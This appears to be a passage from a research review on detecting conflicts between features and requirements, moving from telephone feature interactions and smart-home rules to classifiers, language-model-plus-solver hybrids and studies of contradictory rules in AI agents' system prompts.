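$$\text{Screening (A)}:\ (A \to C) \Rightarrow (A \to \text{announcement})$$

Forwarding creates the connection that screening removes, and one of the filter's six rules flags this pattern. Another flags services that the same user triggers on the same connection, as in the busy-line example, and a third flags two services that could redirect a call to each other forever. The filter compares each pair of services with the users in every possible role, which takes up to 24 comparisons when three users and an announcement are involved. It ignores the contents of screening lists and assumes that every number matches, so it flags screening and forwarding even if nobody has blocked C. This is acceptable because a more careful check follows. Reiff-Marganiec reports that a more detailed filter by Nakamura and colleagues removed about half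 of all combinations, and that about 42% of the rest did interact.

Formal analysis uses a model of each feature's behaviour, $F$, as well as a property $\varphi$ that the feature should guarantee. Two features interact if each guarantees its own property but their combination, written $F_1 \oplus F_2$, does not guarantee both:

$$F_1 \models \varphi_1, \qquad F_2 \models \varphi_2, \qquad F_1 \oplus F_2 \not\models \varphi_1 \land \varphi_2$$

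A search for boundary conditions starts from the goals alone, whereas this method also tests how particular features are designed to meet them. The number of states grows so fast that most researchers examined only some of the possible behaviours. Reiff-Marganiec cites a complete check of four users with two features as a recent success. Adding a feature also changes the basic telephone service, so a property that engineers proved for the old network may not hold for the new one.

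Calder and colleagues considered the results mixed. Formal work had greatly improved researchers' understanding, but most experiments were small and tested interactions that were already known. Exceptions included two public contests in which the competing methods found unexpected interactions. Companies rarely disclosed their methods, so the effect on real networks was hard to judge.

Both approaches require a description of every feature before release. These descriptions became harder to obtain when governments opened telephone networks to competition, because rival firms did not want to share their designs.

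### Detection in the running network

A feature manager is a program that sits between the features and the rest of the network. It receives the messages they exchange, such as "the line is busy" or "connect this caller to that number". Reiff-Marganiec specifies that it must be able to intercept, delay and block these messages, and return the features to an earlier state.

Dave Marples and Evan Magill designed a manager that needs no prior information about the features. It assumes an interaction whenever more than one feature responds to the same event. When a second call reaches the busy line, call waiting responds with an alert and forward-on-busy responds with a new number. The manager holds back both responses, rolls the features back to their state before the call arrived, works out the possible outcomes, and commits to one using a fixed order of precedence.

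The manager can intervene only while it can still withhold or undo a feature's effects. Reiff-Marganiec therefore assumes that features have no side effects beyond changes to a few known variables, such as the status of the line. A feature that could charge a credit card directly would violate that assumption, because restoring the feature's earlier state would not refund the money.

The manager also has limited information. It receives the messages and can interpret them, but it has no access to another company's code, documentation or internal data. Calder and colleagues add that in an open market nobody can even list all the services in use. The messages also don't show why a subscriber wanted a feature. In the screening case, a single event doesn't reveal the conflict. When A dials B, the screening feature allows the call, and only the forwarding feature responds, by redirecting it. A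 manager that waits for two responses to one event finds nothing unless it also presents the new destination to A's screening feature. The original method suited a private office exchange, where one switch controls the whole call. Reiff-Marganiec extended it to such sequences of events and to calls that several switches control.

Some managers use more information. One kind has a table of which pairs of features are compatible, so somebody has to assess each new feature against all the existing ones. Another kind runs each feature alone in an isolated test network, records its behaviour, and uses the record later in live calls. Calder and colleagues found that managers with prior knowledge produced the best resolutions. But run-time detection is attractive mainly because it can handle features nobody has described in advance, and a manager that depends on prior knowledge loses much of that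 advantage.

After detecting a clash, many managers end the call. Calder and colleagues defend this option because losing a single call matters little, and a cleverer resolution may be slow and still confuse the users. Their argument would not apply to an emergency call or to a machine in flight. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, 2023) proposes a method for autonomous drones that temporarily relaxes one or more requirements so that all the conflicting features can keep working in part. Earlier methods choose one feature and disable the rest. Partial service makes sense when a requirement can be partly met, such as how closely a drone follows its route. It does not help with A's call, because the network either connects A to C or does not.

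### Interactions that people want

Zave objects that most of the literature treats every interaction between features as a fault. Subscribers sometimes want one feature to change what another does, as when forwarding to an assistant suppresses voice mail. Features can also improve one another. Suppose a physician calls a patient from home, and an identification feature shows the patient the physician's professional number. If the patient calls back later, a second feature attached to that number finds the physician wherever they are.

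Zave writes that whether an interaction is good or bad is "often subjective". Suppose Alice forwards calls to Bob, Bob forwards calls to Carol, and somebody calls Alice. If Alice is on vacation and Bob, her secretary, is temporarily working at Carol's phone, the call should go on to Carol's phone. If Bob is on vacation, Carol is his secretary, and Alice is using his office, the call should stop at Bob's phone because Alice is there to answer it.

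The forwarding settings and the messages when the call arrives are identical in both cases, so a detector that relies only on them cannot be right both times. It can establish that one feature affects another, but whether the effect is a fault depends on what the subscribers want. A detector that reports every effect will raise many false alarms, and one that blocks every effect will disable combinations that people rely on. An AI agent that finds a conflict during a task can often ask someone, but a feature manager has to decide while the caller waits.

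### Automation rules in smart homes

Smart-home owners now write rules that resemble telephone features, such as "turn off the living-room plug at night" and "switch on the camera when everyone is out". If the camera is plugged into that socket, the two rules conflict when the house is empty at night. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives this example and another in which a robot vacuum cleans on a schedule, a motion sensor in the hall registers that somebody is home, and the front door unlocks during the day when somebody is home. When the vacuum drives through the hall of an empty apartment during the day, it triggers the sensor and the door unlocks. The system has followed every rule the owner wrote, but it has broken an unwritten instruction to keep the door locked when nobody is there.

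The study tested whether software can find such problems before anyone switches the rules on. The team took 203 rules from public collections and manufacturers' documentation, adapted them where necessary, and placed them in 70 simulated apartments. They labelled 88 rules as conflicting, 38 of which gave contradictory commands to one device. Another 31 clashed through their effects on the surroundings, as when a heater warms a room until a window opens, and the cold air then restarts the heater. The remaining 19 clashed through longer chains of physical effects, as with the plug and the vacuum.

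SHACR gives a language model a graph of linked facts about where each device is, what it affects, and which rules use it. The table compares SHACR with language models given only the rule text and with two older checkers that the team rebuilt from published descriptions.

| Method | Conflicting rules found, of 88 | Other rules wrongly flagged, of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| VISCR, older checker | 33 | 14 |
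| IoTC², older checker | 38 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rule text | 42 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rule text | 56 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with graph | 70 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with graph and seven examples | 79 | 0 |

The older checkers found none of the 50 indirect conflicts because they look only for opposite commands to the same device. Adding the graph raised the share that Claude found from 48% to 80%. Marghalani and colleagues conclude that the graph matters more than the choice of model. But the graph both organized the information and supplied facts missing from the rules, and the comparison did not separate these effects. A stronger model might guess that a vacuum could set off a motion sensor, but no model can work out from the rule text which socket the camera uses. Giving the model the same facts as a plain list would show how much the graph's structure contributes.

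The last row is probably too favourable, as the team acknowledges, because they chose four of the seven examples to correct the kinds of false alarm that SHACR had just raised on the same apartments.

The older checkers' 14 false alarms show how much these scores depend on the labels. Some are mistakes, such as flagging a lamp that turns on below 200 lux and off above 800, since the light level cannot be both. Others involve a smoke alarm that unlocks a door which another rule keeps locked while the residents are out. Those commands conflict, but anyone would want the smoke alarm to take priority. The team also counts a pair of irrigation rules as harmless because, in its view, their conditions do not overlap. One rule starts the irrigation when the soil is dry, and the other stops it when rain is detected. But rain can begin while the soil is still dry, and then both rules apply. Most gardeners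 would want the rain rule to take priority, but neither rule specifies this.

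## Finding conflicts in requirements written in ordinary language

A smart home runs on a few dozen short rules, but an industrial specification can contain thousands of requirements, written as ordinary sentences by several teams. Few of them are in a form that a solver could check. Most tools that search such documents split the text into single requirements, pair them, and label each pair as conflicting, redundant (two wordings of one demand) or neutral.

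Even labeling a single pair of requirements as a conflict can take some interpretation. In *A transfer learning approach for automatic conflicts detection*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give an example of a conflict in which one requirement calls for a Java compiler to compile the software and the other calls for a Python interpreter to run the program. To agree, a reader must know that a Python interpreter cannot run what a Java compiler produces, and assume that "the software" and "the program" are the same thing. If the system has one part in each language, its developers can meet both requirements.

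### Similar wording and shared subjects

The simplest methods assume that conflicting requirements are about the same thing. The *Supervised Semantic Similarity-based Conflict Detection Algorithm* (2022) works in two phases. It first converts each requirement into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

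$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Pairs of requirements with high cosine similarity become candidates. The program then extracts the entities mentioned in each requirement and treats a large overlap as a sign of conflict.

But word overlap only shows that two requirements are related. "Answer every customer within 24 hours" and "answer every customer within 48 hours" share almost every word, and an assistant that answers within 24 hours satisfies both. The mail assistant's 24-hour rule and its legal-approval rule have no words in common, yet they can conflict. Darif, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models*, tried an older similarity method on a related task, finding pairs in which one requirement is a prerequisite for the other. On three automotive specifications, only 18% to 30% of the pairs the method proposed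 were correct.

### Classifiers trained on labelled pairs

A classifier learns the difference between the labels from examples. The one that Wang's group built uses two encoders, programs that turn sentences into vectors. The encoders, Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, learned in different ways, so their vectors capture somewhat different things. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the Sentence-BERT vectors for two requirements, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the SimCSE vectors, the classifier receives all four plus the two differences:

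$$[\,u_1,\ u_2,\ u_1-u_2,\ w_1,\ w_2,\ w_1-w_2\,]$$

A small neural network with two hidden layers turns this list into a probability for each label. Because neutral pairs are so common in real documents, a network can score well in training by learning little else. The group therefore used a variant of focal loss, a penalty that shrinks for pairs the network already gets right:

$$-\,w\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

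Here p is the probability the network gives the correct label, w is a weight for that label, and γ controls how much the penalty shrinks. With γ = 2, the penalty is multiplied by 0.01 for a pair at p = 0.9 and by 0.25 for a pair at p = 0.5. The training also uses transfer learning. The encoders start with what they learned from general text, then train on requirement pairs from other projects together with some from the target project.

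The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reported conflicts that are real, and recall, the share of real conflicts that the tool reports. On 30,000 sentence pairs split equally among the three labels, the classifier reached an average F1 of 91.2%. Its predecessor SR-BERT, from *Transfer learning for conflict and duplicate detection in software requirement pairs* (2023), reached 82.6%. The newer paper's headline improvement of 10.4% is this 8.6-point difference divided by SR-BERT's score.

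These pairs are a poor substitute for conflicting requirements. They come from manuals, documentation and other texts about software, and were originally labeled "contradiction", "entailment" or "neutral". Wang and colleagues renamed the first two labels "conflict" and "duplicate". A much simpler method based on weighted word counts scored 85.7%, ahead of SR-BERT, so the labels can often be predicted from vocabulary alone.

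The group also tested the classifier on requirements for drones, medical records and safety certification, and on a mixed collection of public documents. Conflicts are rare in all four sets. F1 scores weighted by the number of pairs under each label were at least 99%, but they mostly reflect success on neutral pairs. Macro recall, which counts both labels equally, was between 50% and 68%. Since the classifier recognized nearly all neutral pairs, its recall on conflicts follows from a simple calculation:

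$$\text{recall on conflicts} \approx 2 \times \text{macro recall} - 100\%$$

The best result, 67.6% on the drone requirements, therefore means the classifier found about 35% of the conflicts. With some training data, it found none in the certification set and still labelled 99.9% of the pairs correctly, which implies only about one pair in a thousand was a conflict. In its better runs, almost every conflict it reported was real, so its main weakness was missing conflicts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles with conditions, chains of reasoning and logical constraints, which are all common in latent conflicts.

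More training data would help, but public examples are scarce. SR-BERT's developers had to modify existing collections to get enough. Other researchers generate examples by having a language model paraphrase or contradict a real requirement, and *Natural Language Inference for Consistency Checking in Requirements Engineering* extends this approach for the car industry. But a generated contradiction tends to stay close to the original requirement, so the classifier may learn to look for near-copies.

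### Language models combined with logic

In a hybrid system, a language model interprets the sentences and a program with fixed rules decides whether they conflict. Darif and colleagues count ALICE, a system from 2024, among the few earlier attempts to use a language model to find relations between requirements. ALICE first splits each requirement into a condition and an effect, then works through a decision tree of seven questions. It answers some with grammatical and mathematical rules and others with GPT-3.

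Four questions concern the effects. Do the requirements restrict the same thing? Does one effect include the other? Are the required actions exact opposites? If not, are they still incompatible, like painting a car red and painting it blue? The other three are whether there are conditions, whether they are the same, and whether they can hold at the same time. Many latent conflicts depend on the last question.

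ALICE's developers tested it on requirements for an electric bus. One requirement set a signal to "true" when a measured value exceeded zero, and another gave the same signal a configurable value when a certain parameter was on. ALICE correctly reported a conflict, because both conditions could hold at once. In another pair, one requirement applied when a value was above a threshold and the other when it was below. GPT-3 did not classify these conditions as mutually exclusive, so ALICE wrongly reported a conflict.

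SAT-LLM, which Fazelnia, Mirakhorli and Bagheri (2024), in *Translation Titans, Reasoning Challenges*, introduced, checks a whole set of requirements at once. GPT-4 translates each sentence into first-order logic, and a solver called Z3 tests whether all the formulas can be true together. In the paper's example, an administrator must approve transactions, approval requires access to a database, and the administrator must not have that access:

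$$\forall t\ \text{Approve}(admin,t)$$

$$\forall x\,\forall y\ \bigl(\text{Approve}(x,y)\rightarrow \text{Access}(x,db)\bigr)$$

$$\neg\,\text{Access}(admin,db)$$

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. When Z3 finds such a contradiction, it tests subsets of the formulas until it isolates the minimal conflicting sets, which the developers can revise.

ALICE checks whether two requirements' conditions can hold at the same time, but it only compares pairs. SAT-LLM can find conflicts among larger sets of requirements, but its solver only looks for one situation that satisfies every formula. It therefore misses a conflict that arises only in certain circumstances, as with the care robot's rules, unless an engineer adds those circumstances to the formulas.

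This may explain some of SAT-LLM's misses. In one type of miss, one requirement stops an operation under a certain condition and another forbids the operation altogether. Never running the operation satisfies both, so such a pair probably doesn't conflict.

Hybrids also depend on accurate translation. Fazelnia and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 translated terms inconsistently, using "allow", "permit" and "stop" interchangeably despite their different implications, which could hide a contradiction from the solver. They gave it a protocol that prescribes one term for each group of synonyms, treats "stop" as "not allow", groups "add", "remove" and "update" under "modify", and splits compound sentences. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports that one earlier tool correctly formalized 71% of 222 automotive requirements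 at Bosch. If such errors were independent, the tool would translate both requirements in a pair correctly about half the time, and all three in a set of three about 36% of the time.

An engineer who cannot read the formulas can still check them through examples. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a tool that compares candidate translations using short sequences of events. Each sequence that the reviewer accepts or rejects eliminates many candidates. On five sets of safety-critical requirements, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier methods and reduced manual checking by a factor of up to 10.83. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes a commercial hybrid that hides the logic and presents each finding as a question with two possible answers. This makes the method easier to use, but a user who sees only the question is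 less likely to notice a mistranslation.

### Results with a more recent model

Darif and colleagues labelled the kind of dependency in 813 pairs of requirements from specifications for adaptive headlights, automated parking and a traffic-jam assistant. Only 15 pairs were conflicts. For each new pair, their program retrieves similar labelled pairs as examples for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, which chooses a label, explains it and rates its confidence. The program discards any dependency rated below full confidence.

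The table compares this method with the two hybrids. Its figures for SAT-LLM count individual requirements rather than conflicting sets. SAT-LLM found 12 of the 15 conflicting sets, including all four that contain three or more requirements, while GPT-4 alone found five.

| Method | Test material | Conflicts | Recall | Precision | Baseline: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE | 87 constructed pairs | 61 | 75% | 83% | GPT-3 alone: 32%, 80% |
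| ALICE | 1,071 pairs from the bus project | about 25 | 60% | 94% | GPT-3 alone: 0%, 0% |
| SAT-LLM | 55 requirements for a broker system | 15 sets | 83% | 100% | GPT-4 alone: 31%, 85% |
| GPT-5.4 with examples | 310 headlight pairs | 10 | 60% | 86% | GPT-5.4 without examples: 30%, 53% |

The samples are small. ALICE's percentages on the bus project imply that it found 15 of 25 conflicts and raised one false alarm. On the constructed pairs, it was right 72% of the time, but a program that called every pair a conflict would have been right 70%. The SAT-LLM team wrote three of the four larger sets for the experiment. The tests of both hybrids also compared them with models that are now old, so the results don't show how much adding logic would improve a current one.

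Given examples, GPT-5.4 found six of the ten headlight conflicts and raised one false alarm. But the version designed for new systems found none of the four conflicts in test pairs from the parking specification when its examples came from the headlight specification. A company starting a new project would also have to use examples from another specification, since it would have no labelled pairs of its own.

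The labels are also uncertain. The two people who labelled the pairs each had more than five years of experience in requirements engineering, but their agreement score was 0.43, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They had to settle many cases by discussion.

### What pairwise labels miss

A pairwise tool would correctly label every pair in the database example neutral. Checking triples is hardly practical, because 500 requirements contain more than 20 million of them. Reading the whole set at once is more promising. In an experiment in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), researchers gave models contradictory statements about the relative positions of several fictional places and invited them to point out any inconsistency. GPT-4o recognized the contradiction in 15% of 380 cases, o1-mini in 91% and o4-mini in 99%. The last two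 are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. But the models were prompted to report inconsistencies, and they did so in a short puzzle where every statement mattered. In a specification, the few relevant requirements are scattered among hundreds of others.

Some conflicts depend on a fact that neither requirement states. In the parking specification, one requirement is to stop the vehicle before a collision, and another is to include "the BCS". A reader can connect them only after learning from elsewhere in the document that the BCS is the brake control system. A tool can retrieve such a fact only if someone wrote it down. ALICE's developers deliberately excluded conflicts that can be recognized only with knowledge of the world. Their example is a car that must be as fast and as fuel-efficient as possible.

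Splitting a document also removes information about where each requirement appeared. The two bus requirements about the same signal came from different sections, one on normal functions and one on manual output. If the document said that manual output overrides everything else, the two would not conflict. ALICE's developers looked for such a rule and found none. A tool that compares all pairs can compare requirements from distant sections, but it needs the headings and any general rules of precedence to judge whether they conflict.

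The usual labels don't record whether a conflict is latent, so it is hard to know how many of the labelled conflicts are. ALICE's categories come closest, separating contradictions without conditions from those with identical conditions and those with different conditions. The last group requires a judgement about whether both conditions can occur together. In the broker system, the four conflicting sets of three or more requirements are latent in the sense that no pair of requirements reveals the conflict. Recognizing the conflict in the Java and Python example takes some technical knowledge, but the conflict doesn't depend on an unusual situation.

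Darif and colleagues give a clearer example of a latent conflict from the headlight system. The system must not give the driver more than three updates or alerts in ten minutes, and it must alert the driver to any malfunction within five seconds. If four separate malfunctions occurred in ten minutes, the system could not meet both requirements. A test set of such pairs would measure the ability to recognize latent conflicts, but most reported scores mix them with contradictions that are visible from the wording.

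### Rare conflicts and false alarms

Conflicts are so rare among all possible pairs that even an accurate detector can produce mostly false reports. As an illustration, suppose a specification has 500 requirements, and therefore 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, of which 50 are real conflicts. A detector with 90% recall finds 45 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 124,700 pairs, it raises about 1,247 false alarms:

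$$\text{precision} = \frac{45}{45 + 1{,}247} \approx 3.5\%$$

The detector would still save work, since an engineer would read 1,292 pairs instead of 124,750. But about 28 of every 29 reports would be wrong, and the engineer might stop taking them seriously. For half the reports to be right at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,800 neutral pairs.

In two of the small tests, the false-alarm rate was below 1%. ALICE flagged one of about 1,046 harmless pairs in the bus project, and GPT-5.4 with examples flagged one of 300. With a recall of 60%, those rates would give a precision on the imaginary specification of about 20% for ALICE and 7% for GPT-5.4. But one false alarm in each test is too few to establish a rate. ALICE wrongly flagged about 9 of the 26 harmless constructed pairs, and general models can also do much worse than 1%. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*,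 Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 check single requirements for defects such as ambiguity and incompleteness. The model typically missed two-thirds of the defects that experts had identified and raised false alarms in 11% of the cases with no defect. They also cite a 2024 study of whole sets of requirements, in which 41% to 61% of GPT-4's reports of ambiguities, conflicts and inconsistencies were right.

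Human review does not necessarily solve the problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) found evidence that language models made people's inspection of requirements worse.

Many tools therefore filter the pairs first. Suppose a filter keeps a tenth of the 124,750 pairs, including 45 of the 50 real conflicts. If the detector's error rates stayed the same on the remaining pairs, it would find about 40 conflicts and raise about 124 false alarms, so about a quarter of its reports would be right. Its false alarm rate would probably rise, because a detector is most likely to mistake a neutral pair for a conflict when the two requirements are similar, and a similarity filter keeps those pairs. If all 1,247 false alarms remained, precision would be about 3%, lower than without the filter because five real conflicts were lost. The filter would still save computing time. ALICE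 took about four hours to check 3,916 pairs, and at that speed all 124,750 would take more than five days.

Filtering can also help a language model detect inconsistencies. In *Combining Established and Emerging Techniques to Detect Inconsistencies in Requirements* (2025), researchers grouped the requirements in a large security document by fixed rules before a language model looked for inconsistencies, which improved both precision and recall. But they had inserted the inconsistencies themselves, so the result doesn't show how many naturally occurring conflicts would be split across groups.

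The detector can't find a conflict that the filter has already discarded. Latent conflicts are especially at risk because their requirements may share few words, as with the two coding rules in Mitsui's experiment. The headlight and parking data can't show how many conflicts a similarity filter would lose, because Darif and colleagues labelled the most similar pairs first and stopped after 813 of the 2,305 possible pairs. Their count therefore omits any conflicts among the less similar pairs.

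A safer filter would group requirements by what they affect, much as Kolberg and Magill's telephone filter compared the connections that each service changed. It would group the two headlight requirements because both control alerts to the driver. It would also group the mail assistant's rules, but only if its data included the fact that answering a customer means sending a message.

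## Checking the standing rules of an AI agent

A company that deploys an AI agent also writes requirements in ordinary language, but a language model acts on them directly, without an engineer first turning them into a design. Most of these requirements are in the system prompt, a text that the developer puts before every conversation and that users seldom see. The prompt describes the agent's role, tools and standing rules.

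These texts can be long. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the system prompts of three coding agents, which write and edit software: Google's Gemini CLI (245 lines), OpenAI's Codex CLI (298), and Anthropic's Claude Code (1,490). Mason also recorded 49 Claude Code sessions and found that, apart from details such as the date and working directory, the prompt changed only when a new version came out. A conflict between two of its rules is therefore present in every session, even when it makes no difference.

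Conflicts accumulate as people add rules. Claude Code's prompt included an instruction to "ALWAYS use" TodoWrite, a task-list tool, but its directions for committing code (saving changes to the project's history) prohibited it. Mason infers that different teams wrote the two parts, or that one team wrote them at different times. A program assembles Gemini CLI's prompt from separate modules. One rule in that prompt requires a sentence of explanation before every tool call, and another limits output to fewer than three lines, so the agent cannot obey both in a task that takes many calls.

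Rules can also outlast their purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025) describes a rule that the code editor Cursor had used to make older models gather more information. GPT-5 did this without encouragement, and the rule made it search repeatedly on small tasks. OpenAI's *prompt guidance* for GPT-6.2 Astra similarly advises developers to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise", because the new model is already more concise.

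The GPT-5 guide's main example is an assistant that schedules medical appointments. One rule forbids scheduling without the patient's explicit consent recorded in the chart. Another requires the assistant to give urgent cases the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. The assistant can obey both if the chart already records consent, but not if an urgent patient has never given it. The prompt also requires the assistant to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, and to direct patients with emergency symptoms to call 911 immediately.

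OpenAI fixes the emergency case by adding an exception under which the assistant skips the lookup. For urgent appointments, the guide changes "without contacting the patient" to "after informing the patient of your actions". This doesn't fully remove the conflict, because a patient can be informed without consenting. If a patient declines the slot, one rule still requires the assistant to assign it and the other still forbids it.

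### Turning rules into test cases

In *Diagnosing Live Within-Policy Instruction Conflicts in LLM Agents with Witnessed Resolution Profiles*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) present WIRE, a procedure that searches a system prompt for such pairs and then tests how models handle them. They applied it to six public prompts. Their running example is a coding assistant with two rules. The first is to refactor inefficient code, which means restructuring it without changing what it does. The second applies when a requested feature already exists, and tells the assistant to inform the user without modifying the code.

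WIRE first extracts the rules by copying each passage that imposes a standing obligation, leaving out headings, explanations and descriptions of what the agent can do. It then encodes each rule as one or more clauses, each with an activation condition and a demand. The refactoring rule becomes "if the code needs refactoring, require an edit that refactors it". The other rule produces several clauses, including "if the requested feature exists, forbid editing the code". Each clause also records which decision it governs, in this case whether to edit a file.

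A program compares clauses from different rules. It discards pairs that govern different decisions, such as edits to two different files. It also discards pairs that can't clash, such as two prohibitions, which an agent can obey by doing nothing. Two required reply styles can clash, but two required phrases normally do not, because one reply can contain both. Preferences such as "try to" or "avoid" do not count. For each remaining pair, a solver checks whether this formula can be true:

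$$\phi_i \land \phi_j \land \kappa_{ij}$$

Here $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are the two activation conditions, and $\kappa_{ij}$ means that the demands conflict. Code can be inefficient and already contain the requested feature, so the solver keeps the example pair.

The solver returns a list of conditions, and WIRE must then find a request that meets them. It first searches collections of real conversations and code changes. If nothing fits, it adds a sentence or two to a real request, and if that fails, it writes a new one. For the example pair, it took a programmer's note about refactoring the code for titles and added a request for a feature that formats titles automatically. A language model then checks that both rules apply to the request. WIRE collects up to ten of these requests, called witnesses, for each pair of rules.

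Finally, WIRE gives each witness to a model five times, together with the original system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges each response against the original wording of the two rules and decides, separately for each rule, whether the rule still applied and whether the model obeyed it.

The six prompts contained 276 rules, which WIRE encoded as 560 clauses. Comparing clauses from different rules within each prompt took 30,944 comparisons and left 170 candidate pairs of rules, for which the team produced 1,402 witnesses. Yan and colleagues describe the 170 as 0.55% of the comparisons, but that figure divides pairs of rules by pairs of clauses. The prompts contain 7,828 pairs of rules, so about 2.2% were candidates. This share varied widely between prompts. The prompt for Lovable, which builds apps, had 36 rules and 60 candidate pairs, almost one in ten of its pairs of rules. The ChatGPT prompt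 had 81 rules but only 22 candidate pairs, fewer than one in a hundred.

Five runs per witness on every model would have produced about 23,000 text responses, but the results include only 13,335. The team excluded a response if the model refused, if the judge could not tell whether the model had obeyed, or if one of the rules no longer applied, for example because the assistant inspected the code and found that the requested feature did not exist.

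### The four possible outcomes

Judging each rule separately gives four possible outcomes: a response follows both rules, only the earlier one in the prompt, only the later one, or neither. Of the judged responses, 35.4% followed both rules. The table gives the percentages for each prompt.

| System prompt | Responses judged | Both | Earlier only | Later only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
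| Manus, general agent | 2,616 | 25.6 | 29.4 | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| OpenHands, coding agent | 4,659 | 52.3 | 10.9 | 23.4 | 13.4 |
| Lovable, app builder | 4,719 | 23.3 | 16.4 | 25.4 | 34.9 |
| mini-SWE-agent, coding agent | 83 | 37.3 | 7.2 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Gemini Diffusion | 526 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 732 | 32.8 | 9.3 | 41.7 | 16.3 |
| All | 13,335 | 35.4 | 17.7 | 24.4 | 22.5 |

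A single pass rate would hide some of these differences. The Manus and Lovable prompts have similar rates of full compliance, but models broke both rules much more often under Lovable's. Models favoured earlier rules under one of the Gemini Diffusion and ChatGPT prompts and later rules under the other. The team never changed the order of the rules, so this does not show that position matters. The favoured rules may have been easier to follow.

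The team tested four models from 2025 on the Manus, OpenHands, Lovable and mini-SWE prompts. Under Lovable's prompt, MiniMax-M2 obeyed both rules in 35.9% of responses, while Llama 4 Scout did so in 10.8% and broke both in 49.4%. The models differed less under OpenHands, where the rate of obeying both rules ranged from 46.3% to 59.5%. When the models obeyed only one rule under Manus, GPT-5 more often followed the later rule and Llama 4 Scout the earlier one.

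In another test, three of the models could call tools and received simulated results. Under the Manus prompt, full compliance rose from 26.0% to 40.0%. Under Lovable's, it rose only from 20.0% to 22.5%, and violations of both rules became slightly more common, at 39.7%. A developer whose agent uses tools therefore can't rely on a test of its written replies.

### How many of the pairs really conflict

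The refactoring pair shows why the 35.4% is difficult to interpret. In 120 runs, models obeyed both rules 34 times, only the refactoring rule 26 times, only the rule against modifying the code 25 times, and neither rule 35 times. If one rule required exactly the action that the other forbade, no run could have obeyed both rules or neither.

The full rules are less exactly opposed than the two clauses. A model can break both by adding a second copy of the feature and leaving the inefficient code alone. It is harder to see how a model could obey both, unless the code did not need refactoring or the judge was wrong. But any response that really obeys both rules shows that they were compatible in that situation. The 35.4% is therefore also a rough minimum for the share of responses that involved no conflict. The true share is probably higher, since a model can fail to find a response that would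 have satisfied both rules.

One rule in the ChatGPT prompt requires the model to generate a requested image directly, without clarifying questions, unless the image includes the user. Another requires it to ask for a photo if the image does include the user. WIRE's witness is a request for two images, one of the Eiffel Tower under storm clouds and one of the user in front of it. The model can generate the first and ask for a photo for the second. This pair is therefore a false alarm under this report's definition of a latent conflict, because each rule governs a different image. GPT-5 still produced all four outcomes on this pair. It sometimes asked unnecessary questions about the ordinary image and sometimes failed to keep to a simple request for a photo.

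This is still useful to a developer, who wants to know which combinations of rules an agent handles badly, whether or not they conflict. But it means the 64.6% of responses that broke at least one rule do not measure the effect of conflict. Models also break rules that conflict with nothing, and the team ran no matched controls, such as the same request with one of the rules removed. The witnesses are also weak evidence of how often users would encounter these problems, because WIRE builds them to activate both rules.

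The judge also adds uncertainty. It agreed with a human rater on 84.2% of individual labels across 466 responses. Each response needs four labels, two for whether the rules applied and two for whether the model obeyed them. If the disagreements were independent, the judge and the human would agree on all four labels for about half the responses. Yan and colleagues therefore rely on large differences between prompts and models rather than on single responses or gaps of a few points.

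The earlier steps did better. The human rater judged 95.0% of 80 extracted rules and 93.8% of 80 encodings faithful to the prompt. The rater also checked 80 pairs that WIRE had classified as compatible and confirmed no missed conflicts. That is encouraging, but a sample of 80 cannot rule out a miss rate of 3% or 4%. A 3% rate across the roughly 30,000 rejected comparisons would mean about 900 missed conflicts.

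WIRE is also designed to compare only two rules at a time, so it would miss a conflict among three, like the travel agent's conflict between the hotel, the flight and the budget.

### Checking the text without running the agent

A static check examines the system prompt without running the agent. The simplest kind looks only at wording. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) ran PromptLint, a rule-based checker, on 407 system prompts. It flagged overlong sentences in 95% of them, vague quantifiers in 87% and inconsistent terminology in 81%. These flaws may be worth fixing, but a prompt made of short, precise sentences can still require and forbid the same action.

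Mason's project, Arbiter, looks for conflicts more directly. In one part, Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by subject and type, such as a mandate or a prohibition. Arbiter has five rules for comparing blocks and compares only those that could plausibly interfere with each other, which reduces about 15,680 possible evaluations to between 100 and 200.

This analysis produced 21 patterns of interference. Mason classed 20 of them as statically detectable, meaning that a program could find them by comparing the blocks' subjects and types, without a language model. Most of the 21 are not conflicts, so we can learn little about latent conflicts from that figure. Thirteen are instructions that appear in several places in slightly different words, such as the rule to read a file before editing it. These copies agree now but could conflict if somebody changed only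 one. Two more are unclear priorities, and two are hidden dependencies between rules. Only the four contradictions about TodoWrite are direct conflicts, though a reader could treat the ban during commits as an exception to the general rule.

The pattern that Mason considered undetectable by such a program is closer to a latent conflict. In plan mode, Claude Code restricts the tools for editing files, while a general rule forbids the agent to use the command line for file operations. Together, these rules leave the agent no permitted way to change a file. The two prohibitions are compatible until a third instruction requires a change. WIRE would miss this conflict too, because it discards pairs of prohibitions and never compares three rules. The restriction may be deliberate, since plan mode is meant for planning.

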